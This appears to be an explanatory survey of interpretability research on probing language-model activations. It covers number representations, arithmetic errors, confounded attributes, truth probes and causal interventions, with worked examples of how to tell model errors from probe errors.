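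Other studies have found a code for overall size. Weber's law is the psychological principle that people notice proportional differences, and *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) tests for something similar in language models. The logarithm of a number explained 55% to 63% of the variation in the distances between activations for different numbers, compared with 8% to 15% for the number of digits. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) also reports that models compress large numbers. The two kinds of code can coexist. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles for repeating features. Its preliminary results suggest that GPT-J would add much less accurately if it used only the line, because that part is noisy.

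A logarithmic code should produce errors proportional to the number. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to read the logarithm of numbers in two notations, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². For Mistral 7B, the median error was 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers. Across the models they tested, comparing two decoded sizes was no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. A separate probe trained to identify the larger number did better, with overall accuracy above 90%. An activation can therefore contain the right order of two numbers even when the decoded sizes are too imprecise to reveal it.

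### Which errors to expect

Each code makes different wrong readings likely. The table gives an example of each for the number 399.

| Source of the error | Expected pattern | Possible reading of 399 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The circle for one digit | one digit changes, usually to a neighbour on the circle | 390 |
| A linear code for the value | a nearby number, with errors of similar size for small and large numbers | 400 |
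| A logarithmic code | an error in proportion to the number | 407 |
| The rough size, with the last digit right | an error that is a multiple of 10 | 409 |

The first row is 390 because 9 and 0 are neighbours on the circle and nothing carries over to the tens. A researcher can look for these patterns by recording the difference between each wrong reading and the true value. The average error alone would not distinguish them.

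The type of probe can also create a pattern in the errors. A probe that reads each digit separately can get one digit wrong and the others right, while a probe trained to predict the whole value will tend to miss by a small amount. An error pattern that appears with both probes would be better evidence about the network.

### The right sum behind a wrong answer

A model's activations can contain information about the correct sum even when its answer is wrong. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* with Gemma 2 2B, which writes its answers to additions such as 327 + 471 one digit at a time. They recorded the activation at the equals sign, just before the answer, and trained probes to read the hundreds digit from it.

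Sun and colleagues used four types of probe: a circular one, a linear one that outputs a single number, a logistic one with a separate score for each digit, and a small neural network. They trained one set to predict the digit the model was about to write and another to predict the correct digit. The model gets only about 1% of these sums wrong, so they selected 800 problems, about half of which it got wrong.

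In the last few layers, every probe type except the linear probe decoded the model's digit with about 92% accuracy and the correct digit with over 90%. The linear probe's failure makes sense if the digits lie on a circle, because they then don't fall in order from 0 to 9 along any straight line.

The accuracy for the correct digit is impressive because a probe that simply copied the model's digit would be right on only about half of these problems. To reach 90% overall, a probe must read the correct digit in at least about 80% of the problems that the model got wrong. The bounds on joint accuracy also imply that both readings were right together on at least 82% of all the problems.

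The probes might have worked out the sum themselves from the two numbers in the question. To check this, Sun and colleagues trained neural-network probes to read those numbers at layer 5. The probes read each digit with 88% to 100% accuracy, but no probe could read the sum well until much later layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes were not just doing the addition. This is reasonable evidence but not proof, since later layers might arrange the two numbers in a way that makes them easier for a probe to add.

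Sun and colleagues think the activations more likely contain "partial, noisy information" about the result than a clean representation of the correct answer. In their view, the probe learns to refine this information, while the model may fail to decode it fully. For example, the activation for 252 + 249 might encode that the sum is close to 500 but not whether it is above or below. The hundreds digit would then be uncertain even though the magnitude was nearly right.

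The probes read only the hundreds digit of the sum, so there is no breakdown of their errors by digit, but Sun and colleagues give one for the model's answers. The model made 3,329 errors in 319,972 additions. The hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of them, the tens digit in about 66%, and the units digit in about 16%. So at least half of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds and tens digits but the right units digit.

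Gemma's errors differ from Llama's, most of which affected a single digit, although the tasks were also different. The number of wrong digits doesn't show how large Gemma's errors were. If the correct answer is 503, then 493 and 813 both get the first two digits wrong, but 493 misses by only 10 and 813 misses by 310.

Sun and colleagues also trained probes that detected, with over 90% accuracy, whether the model would get the hundreds digit wrong. They used one of these probes on word problems and asked the model to redo any step the probe flagged. Even the best instructions corrected only 21 of the 178 real errors the probe found (11.8%).

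Štefánik and colleagues found a weaker version of the same effect in multiplication. When the model gave a wrong product, a probe on at least one layer decoded the correct one in 26.3% of cases. Some of these successes could be due to chance, since a match at any layer counted. The probes also failed to find the correct product at any layer in 26.1% of the cases where the model gave it.

### A number from another attribute

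A probe can also decode a plausible number that belongs to a different property of the right person or place. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) studied this in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They asked about the birth year, death year and start of career of 402 people, and the area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude of 777 places.

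Takagi and colleagues built their probes with partial least squares, which finds a few directions in the activations that vary closely with the labels and predicts a number from them. They trained a probe on one attribute and then applied it to activations from questions about another. If a probe trained on area also ranks places correctly by population, the two attributes may share directions in the activations.

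But large places also tend to have more people, so some transfer is expected even if the model keeps the attributes separate. Takagi and colleagues controlled for this with partial correlation. Let $a$ be the rank correlation between the readings and the attribute of interest, $b$ the one between the readings and the other attribute, and $c$ the one between the two attributes themselves. The partial correlation is

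$$\frac{a - bc}{\sqrt{(1-b^2)(1-c^2)}}$$

Takagi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between birth year and career start in a larger sample of people. If a probe's readings have a correlation of 0.90 with each attribute, their partial correlation with either one, controlling for the other, is only 0.21. Nearly all of the probe's apparent success with one attribute could therefore come from the other.

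This measure has two versions. Fidelity is how well a probe predicts its own attribute after controlling for the other, and contamination is how well it predicts the other attribute after controlling for its own. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were lopsided.

| Probe trained on | Other attribute | Fidelity | Contamination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth year | career start | peak above 0.3 | below 0.2 |
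| Career start | birth year | below 0.2 | above 0.4 |
| Population | area | above 0.7 | below 0.3 |
| Area | population | below 0.6 | above 0.4 |

The probe for career start predicted birth years better than the probe trained on birth years. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models encode well-known attributes more strongly, and that less common ones become mixed up with them. The control accounts for only one other attribute at a time, so a third could still cause some of the overlap.

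If most people in the training data started work at about 25, a probe for the year someone started work can do well by reading the birth year and adding 25. For someone born in 1900 who started work at 60, it would output 1925 instead of 1960. This looks as if the model represents the start year with an error of 35 years, but the activation may contain the correct birth year and nothing about the career. Testing the probe on people who started work unusually early or late would reveal the problem.

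A place's area and population are usually too different numerically for one to replace the other, but a shared code for "large" could make the probe overestimate the population of a vast but sparsely populated region. The estimate would be the right type of quantity with the wrong magnitude, and it wouldn't match any other fact about the place.

Numbers elsewhere in the prompt can have a similar effect. When Takagi and colleagues put example questions and answers about other places or people before the real question, the models' answers shifted towards the average of the examples. The shift was larger with more examples and in smaller models. The probes' readings also shifted, so at least part of the distortion was already in the activations.

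### Entity, attribute and magnitude together

None of these number studies scores the entity, the attribute and the magnitude on the same input. Takagi and colleagues supply the name of the person or place and report rank correlations across many of them. Yuchi and colleagues read sizes without units, and point out that 5 miles is more than 50 metres although 5 is less than 50. The beaker study came closest, but its published scores combine amount and colour.

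A suitable test could use short texts about two towns. Suppose Arden has 40,000 people and covers 90 square kilometres, while Belford has 70,000 people and covers 60. A probe trained to read Arden's population could make errors for several reasons.

| Reading | Entity | Attribute | Magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41,000 | Arden | population | 2.5% too high |
| 400,000 | Arden | population | ten times too high |
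| 70,000 | Belford | population | correct for Belford |
| 90 | Arden | area | correct for the area |
| 60 | Belford | area | correct for Belford's area |

These explanations are only the most likely ones, and the choice of numbers can make them unreliable. The populations of Arden and Belford differ greatly in size but in only one digit, so a reading of 70,000 could also come from a wrong first digit in Arden's population. Populations of 41,352 and 76,918 would avoid this ambiguity because they differ in every digit as well as in size.

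## Whether the mistake is the model's or the probe's

Suppose a network represents every picture correctly, but the identity probe misreads 10% of its activations and the location probe misreads 20%. If the two probes fail independently, the share of pictures that look like mixed cases is

$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$$

That is 260 pictures in 1,000, the same number that independent errors gave for the 1,000 scenes. But here the network located and identified every object correctly, and all 260 mixed cases are probe errors. A count of mixed cases therefore proves nothing about a network until the researcher has established an upper limit on how often the probes misread it.

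The probes' accuracy doesn't provide that limit. Suppose the state is wrong about an object's side in a share $m$ of pictures, and the probe misreads the state in a share $e$, whether or not the state is right. There are only two sides, so misreading a wrong state produces the right answer, and the observed error rate is

$$m(1-e) + (1-m)e$$

An error rate of 20% could mean that the network is always right and the probe misreads 20% of its states, that the probe is perfect and the network is wrong in 20% of pictures, or that the network is wrong in 10% of pictures and the probe misreads 12.5% of states.

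The count of apparent mixed cases is useful if there is an upper limit on how often each probe misreads a state. An apparent mixed case must be real if neither probe has misread it. Suppose the identity probe misreads at most 3% of states and the location probe at most 5%. Misreadings can then affect at most 80 of the 1,000 pictures, so at least 180 of the 260 apparent mixed cases are real. To find such a limit, a researcher needs independent evidence of what the state contains for some pictures, for example from changing the activations and observing the output. A limit based on easy pictures may be too low for dark or cluttered ones, where most of the errors are.

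### What the probe could do without the model

Control tasks and untrained networks protect against probes that give correct answers for the wrong reason, but neither check measures how often a probe decodes correct content incorrectly. The checks still matter for counting mixed cases. A probe that has memorised which backgrounds go with which locations will give the wrong location for objects in front of new backgrounds, and each location error adds a mixed case if the identity probe is right about the object.

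Subtracting a baseline can also hide real content. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives an example with parts of speech. The baseline probe receives a fixed vector for each word, with no context, and correctly labels 75% of the words in a sentence. It fails on "record", which occurs as both a noun and a verb, because both uses have the same vector. A second probe receives a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when it is not the word's most common one. This probe correctly labels 25% of the words, so it scores 50 points below the baseline, although its representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

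Conditional probing avoids this problem by giving the second probe the baseline as well. If $R$ is the representation and $B$ the baseline, the two measures are

$$\text{baselined: } \mathrm{Perf}(R) - \mathrm{Perf}(B), \qquad \text{conditional: } \mathrm{Perf}([R;B]) - \mathrm{Perf}(B)$$

In the example, the conditional measure is 25 points instead of −50, because the combined probe labels every word correctly.

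The same method can detect a location probe that reads identity instead. Suppose 80% of cubes are on the left and 80% of spheres are on the right, and the activations encode shape but not location. A location probe can reach 80% accuracy by outputting "left" for every cube and "right" for every sphere. In 1,000 pictures, it will produce about 200 cases in which the model appears to represent the right object in the wrong place. If the researcher uses the true shape as the baseline, accuracy is 80% with or without the activations, so the conditional measure is zero.

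### Letting the probe decline to answer

A probe that can output only "left" or "right" will output one of them even when the activation contains no location. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, studied this problem with probes for truth. They collected true and false statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, and added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They labelled the added statements "neither" because a model can't have learned whether they are true. They tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

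Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three of their probes only to separate true from false. To let these probes abstain, they used conformal prediction, which converts a score into a set of labels designed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. They counted a set with exactly one label as a confident reading and any other set as "neither". The probes still often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false. Probes trained on all three classes did much better.

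A two-way probe measures position along a single line from false to true. Activations with no truth value may differ from the others in a direction that the probe ignores, so they can fall anywhere on that line, not just in the middle. In the best three-way probe, the directions for true and false were also far from exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that even a score of 0.5 from a two-way probe could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe is weak.

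A location probe could have a third output, "no location", trained on examples in which the object is completely hidden. A correct identity with no location would then count as an incomplete state, not a mixed one. However, the probe might learn only superficial features of the third-class examples. Invented names are unusual strings of letters, so a probe trained on them might detect strange words instead of missing knowledge. Similarly, a location probe might detect that an object is hidden instead of detecting that the model represents no location for it. Training on several kinds of examples and testing on a kind left out of training would reduce this risk.

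Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also point out that the training labels record what is true in the world, not what the model represents, and adding a third output does not solve this problem. If a model consistently places certain cities in the wrong country, a probe trained on enough of those cities can learn to output the right country anyway. The probe then hides the model's error, whereas in other cases a probe introduces errors the model did not make.

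### Combinations that the model may never use

A probe for a combination of features can succeed even if the network never combines them, because the probe can combine them itself. Suppose the activation along one direction is 1 when an object is red and 0 otherwise, and the activation along another is 1 when the object is square and 0 otherwise. The sum is 2 only for a red square, so a linear probe can detect red squares by adding the two values and applying a threshold of 1.5.

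The exclusive or (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present, is a harder test. Let $s(a,b)$ be a weighted sum of the two features plus a constant. For any choice of weights,

$$s(1,0) + s(0,1) = s(0,0) + s(1,1)$$

To detect the XOR, the probe would need both terms on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative, which is impossible. If a linear probe can read an XOR, the activations must contain more than the sum of two separate features.

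A binding can be an XOR of two features. Suppose every picture contains a red object and a blue one, side by side, and one of them is a square and the other a circle. The two features are "red is on the left" and "the square is on the left". The red object is the circle if exactly one of these is true and the square otherwise, so a probe for the pairing of color and shape is a probe for their XOR.

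One researcher tested whether such combinations are readable in LLaMA-2-13B, expecting that they would not be. The inputs were statements about the locations of cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half of all the statements contained "not". At layer 14, a linear probe could detect almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of the two features "begins with 'Alice:'" and "contains 'not'" (their XOR). The model has no obvious use for this information. Another researcher's early attempt, with a different model and product reviews, gave a weaker result, with over 90% accuracy for each feature but at most 75% for their XOR.

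Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a probe can find the XOR of two features. One is that the model processes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, perhaps because both depend on some of the same attention heads. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a small but consistent difference could be enough for a probe to detect. Another is that early layers compute many combinations because they cannot determine which ones later layers will need. A third is that any large network produces such combinations by chance, but the first researcher rejected this after repeating the test on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. The debate remains open, but none of these explanations requires the model to use the XOR that a probe has found.

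Unused combinations can also make a probe for a single feature unreliable. Suppose a location probe is trained only on pictures of cubes. For cubes, "on the left" and "either on the left or a sphere, but not both" are always both true or both false, so the probe will rely on both signals. For spheres, the second signal reverses. If the two signals are equally strong, they cancel out and the probe does no better than chance. The network would seem to recognise spheres but not encode their locations, although it encoded them correctly. Training on every combination of shape and side prevents this. In practice, the combined signals seem to be weaker than the single ones, which would reduce the error. In LLaMA-2-13B, a truth probe trained on the "Alice:" statements worked well on the "Bob:" statements, but probes transferred less well from statements without "not" to those with it.

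Hewitt argues that content can matter even if the network doesn't use it for its own predictions, because other people may adapt the network for a different task. On this view, a successful probe sets a lower limit on what anyone can extract. That is a good reason to value successful probes, but it doesn't help explain failures, because a wrong reading of a pairing can't explain a wrong answer if nothing in the network depends on that pairing.

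### Agreement between two probes

In August 2026, a forum post proposed a quick test for whether a wrong reading comes from false content or from missing content. The test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and about 4,000 simulated login sessions. In these sessions, the account locks permanently after three failed login attempts, and writing is allowed only after a successful login. A session is in one of six states: logged in, locked, rule broken, or logged out with zero, one or two failed attempts. The text never names the current state, and the third failure produces the same error message as the first two, so a reader has to count the failures to know that the account is locked.

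A linear probe identified the state correctly 88.6% of the time, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common state and 76.9% for a classifier that saw only the text. When the state depended on the order of events, the probe was right 80.8% of the time, while no method that ignores order could exceed 60.4%. An untrained copy of the model scored much lower. A control task with meaningless labels showed that the probe could partly memorise phrasing at early layers, so the main results come from layer 18, although accuracy was highest at layer 4.

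The main weakness was in counting. In cases that depended on the order of events, the probe chose correctly between "two failures" and "locked" only 50.8% of the time, and no layer did meaningfully better. Accuracy rose only to 56% in a second set of sessions that stated the rules at the start.

The test for the source of these errors uses two new probes, each trained on a different half of the training data. Both should give the same wrong answer if the model stored a definite but wrong state, whereas their guesses should differ if the activation contained nothing about the state. The new probes agreed on only 34% of the inputs that the original probe had misread. The highest agreement for any pair of confused states was 62%. The post concludes that the model had kept no count at all, rather than a wrong one, even though the original probe had made these errors with 79% to 93% confidence.

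This is a useful check, and it takes little compute because the network doesn't have to process the inputs again. But the 34% needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance, which depends on the states the probes actually chose between. Two independent guesses agree 17% of the time among six equally likely states, and at least 50% of the time between two states. The usual correction for chance, which puts guessing at zero and a perfect score at one, works for agreement as well as for accuracy. It gives 0.21 for six equally likely states, which is some agreement beyond chance, and −0.32 for two, which is less agreement than chance.

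Two probes can also agree when the activations don't contain the information the probes are trained to read. Suppose "two failures" and "locked" produce indistinguishable activations, but 70% of the training examples with those activations are locked. Both probes will learn to predict "locked" every time, so they will agree completely and be wrong on every session with two failures. To rule this out, a researcher could train two more probes on the text alone and see how often they agree on the same inputs.

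The two new probes can also disagree when the content is there. Each has more than a thousand weights to fit for each state and only half of the training data, so they may differ because they have too few examples. Testing them on the original probe's errors makes this more likely, because those errors tend to fall near the boundary between two labels, where small differences between probes change the answer. If agreement rises steadily as the researcher adds training data, the probes were probably short of examples. It would also help to know how often the two probes agree where the original probe was right.

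In the same experiment, the probe correctly identified "two failures" 82% of the time immediately after a failed attempt. This fell to 34% after two to four uneventful turns and to 10% after five to eight, mostly because the probe classified the state as "locked". For sessions that really were locked, accuracy rose from 59% to as high as 96% as uneventful turns accumulated. Random guesses would not drift in one direction like this. Either the model's own state moves towards "locked", or the activation records how long ago the last failure was and the probe classifies a long gap as "locked". In the second case, the activation would contain correct information about the time since the last failure, and the probe would wrongly decode it as the account's status.

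The model's behaviour could help decide between these explanations. Another login attempt is allowed after two failures but not once the account is locked, so a researcher could check whether the model becomes less likely to try again as uneventful turns accumulate. The post describes a plan for such a test, but its author did not run it. So far the evidence comes from one small model and one simulated task.

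### Removing and correcting content

All the checks so far compare readings with other readings. A causal test changes the activation and measures the effect on the output. Harding defines two such changes, which test her criteria of use and misrepresentation. Both rely on a set of accurate probes that could plausibly read the activation much as the later layers do. If the later layers could take only a weighted sum, for example, all the probes in the set should be linear.

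An *ablate* intervention $a$ makes every probe for the property $Z$ less certain:

$$H\big(g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

where $g_Z(h(s))$ is the list of probabilities that the probe gives for the possible labels and $H$ is their entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the output gets worse, the network was using the information. A *correct* intervention moves every probe's prediction closer to the true label:

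$$D\big(p_Z(s)\,\|\,g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) < D\big(p_Z(s)\,\|\,g_Z(h(s))\big)$$

where $p_Z(s)$ is the true label and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the output improves, the activation misrepresented $Z$.

Both interventions also have to leave the predictions for every other property nearly unchanged. Without this condition, a researcher might remove the information about which nouns in a sentence are singular, see the model choose the wrong verb form, and conclude that the model used that information. But the intervention might also have disrupted information about the sentence's grammatical structure, which could have caused the error. Nobody can check every property or every plausible probe. Harding suggests training several probes for each property and treating them as a sample, which takes little extra compute because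 the activations are already available.

In a mixed case, the correct intervention should change only the wrong dimension. Suppose a network names the object in a picture and points to it, and the location probe gives a wrong reading. The table lists the expected effects on pointing, while naming should stay the same throughout.

| What the activation contains | Remove the location information | Correct the location |
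| --- | --- | --- |
| A wrong location that later layers use | pointing improves from wrong to a guess | pointing becomes right |
| No location | no change | pointing becomes right |
| The right location, which the probe misread | pointing gets worse | little or no change |
| A location that later layers don't use | no change | no change |

The first two rows show why correction alone is not enough to identify misrepresentation. Supplying the right location helps both a network that had the wrong one and a network that had none. If the activations carry information about location in general, Harding's definition counts both as misrepresenting this particular input. Removing the information about this input's location distinguishes the two networks, because only the one with a wrong location has any to remove.

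The first row also shows a problem with Harding's test for use, which counts information as used on an input if removing it makes the output worse. Removing false information should make the output better. Researchers should therefore first establish that a network uses location on pictures where it represents location correctly, and then apply the correct intervention to the pictures where the represented location seems wrong.

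A large enough change to an activation can produce the right answer regardless of what the activation contained before, as in the noun-action experiments. One safeguard is to copy values that the network itself produces. Geiger and colleagues describe interchange interventions, which set part of a network to the value it would have for a different input. To correct the cube's location, a researcher could run the network on a picture with a cube on the left and copy only the part of the activation that carries location.

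Geiger and colleagues also require that changing two different parts gives the same result in either order. If correcting colour and then location gives a different result from correcting location first, the network probably doesn't store the two separately, and it makes less sense to call one right and the other wrong.

An intervention needs separate scores for how often it changes the intended property and how often it leaves the others unchanged, because it can succeed at the first and fail at the second. In Baldwin's Othello example, changing the disc on one square also changed the disc on a neighbouring square. An intervention that changes location as intended in 90 of 100 pictures and preserves colour in 60 has an average score of 75%, but it does both in only 50 to 60 pictures, by the same bounds that apply to joint accuracy.

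A random control is just as important, because pushing an activation in any direction can disturb the output. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad moved activations along the "true" direction and against it, just before a model completed a statement such as "The city of Riga is in". For each direction they measured the change in the log-probability of the correct ending, $\Delta_c$, and of a random ending of the same length, $\Delta_r$. The effect specific to truth is

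$$(\Delta_c^{+} - \Delta_c^{-}) - (\Delta_r^{+} - \Delta_r^{-})$$

This effect was 0.44 for the direction from their best probe and 0.16 for the direction from a simpler probe based on the difference between average activations. These figures are averages over 48 combinations of model and dataset, divided by the remaining variation. A third probe reached 0.41, although it was much less accurate and transferred poorly to new subjects. A direction can therefore influence the output and still be a poor guide to what a particular activation contains.

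### Probe scores and behaviour

Many studies compare a probe's output with the model's behavior without intervening on the model. For syntax, the two are barely related. Even the best of the three probes that Agarwal and colleagues tested explained only about 5% of the variation between models in overall performance on grammar tests.

Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement, which covers choices such as "himself" or "herself", had a significant relationship with any of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about this result because of a control probe that they trained to recover how similar in meaning two words with the same part of speech are. Its scores should have had nothing to do with syntax, but they were strongly correlated with the models' performance on irregular word forms. A probe and a task can therefore be correlated without sharing any syntactic content,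 perhaps because some models have activations that are better for many purposes.

On individual sentences, the probe's attempt to find the key grammatical link and the model's choice both succeeded or both failed only 40% to 60% of the time, about as often as they would if the two were unrelated. For example, if the probe finds the link in 60% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 80%, they will match by chance in 56%. This doesn't show whether the probe or the model is at fault. The probe may misread the link, or the model may encode the link but not use it for this choice.

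When a probe reads the right content and the model gives the wrong answer, researchers often say that the model knows more than it shows. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found a simpler explanation for many such cases. The study tested models on whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning.

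Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" every time, so it was right in exactly half the cases. But a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is chance. Villuri and colleagues then measured an AUC of 0.887 for the margin, which is the model's own score for "yes" minus its score for "no". Computing the margin requires no probe and no access to the activations.

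The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was above zero for all 1,200 conclusions. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would switch to "no". Moving only that threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect (82%). The examples lowered the average margin to the threshold while mostly preserving how the conclusions ranked by margin.

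| Model | Correct answers | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Correct with a fitted threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model gave neither "yes" nor "no" in 113 of its responses, which counted as wrong. Using the margin avoids this problem because the margin doesn't depend on what the model writes.

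Villuri and colleagues compare the AUCs of the probe and the margin to diagnose why a model's answers carry no information. If both AUCs are high, the threshold is wrong and can be corrected by changing one number. If only the probe's AUC is high, the activations contain information that the output does not reflect. If both are near chance, no linear probe can recover the information.

The threshold does not explain all of the mistakes. On the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong, a probe recovered the right verdict 63% of the time. In a second task, the smallest model had to check an ant's final position after a series of moves on a grid. With two or three moves, the AUC was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe, so the output lacked more of the information than it did in the logic task. With four to six moves, both were close to chance (0.54 and 0.58).

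Part of the probe's success on the logic task also came from the conclusions alone. With the premises removed, its AUC was still 0.82, probably because many invalid conclusions sounded less plausible. When the invalid conclusion used the same words with their roles swapped, the AUC was 0.92 with the premises and only 0.59 without them, so the probe depended on the reasoning in those cases. Villuri and colleagues tested only synthetic tasks in English, on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and did not change the threshold inside the network.

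A misplaced threshold can look exactly like a mixed case. A vision-language model that names objects correctly but answers "left" to every question about location will seem to misplace every object on the right. If the difference between its scores for "left" and "right" still depends on where the object is, its internal state may well be correct about location. The same check would suit the noun-action failures, where the model chooses among eight words. A researcher could subtract each word's average score, to remove any general preference for that word, and see whether the correct word then scores highest. If it usually does, the probe has found little beyond what was already in the model's output.
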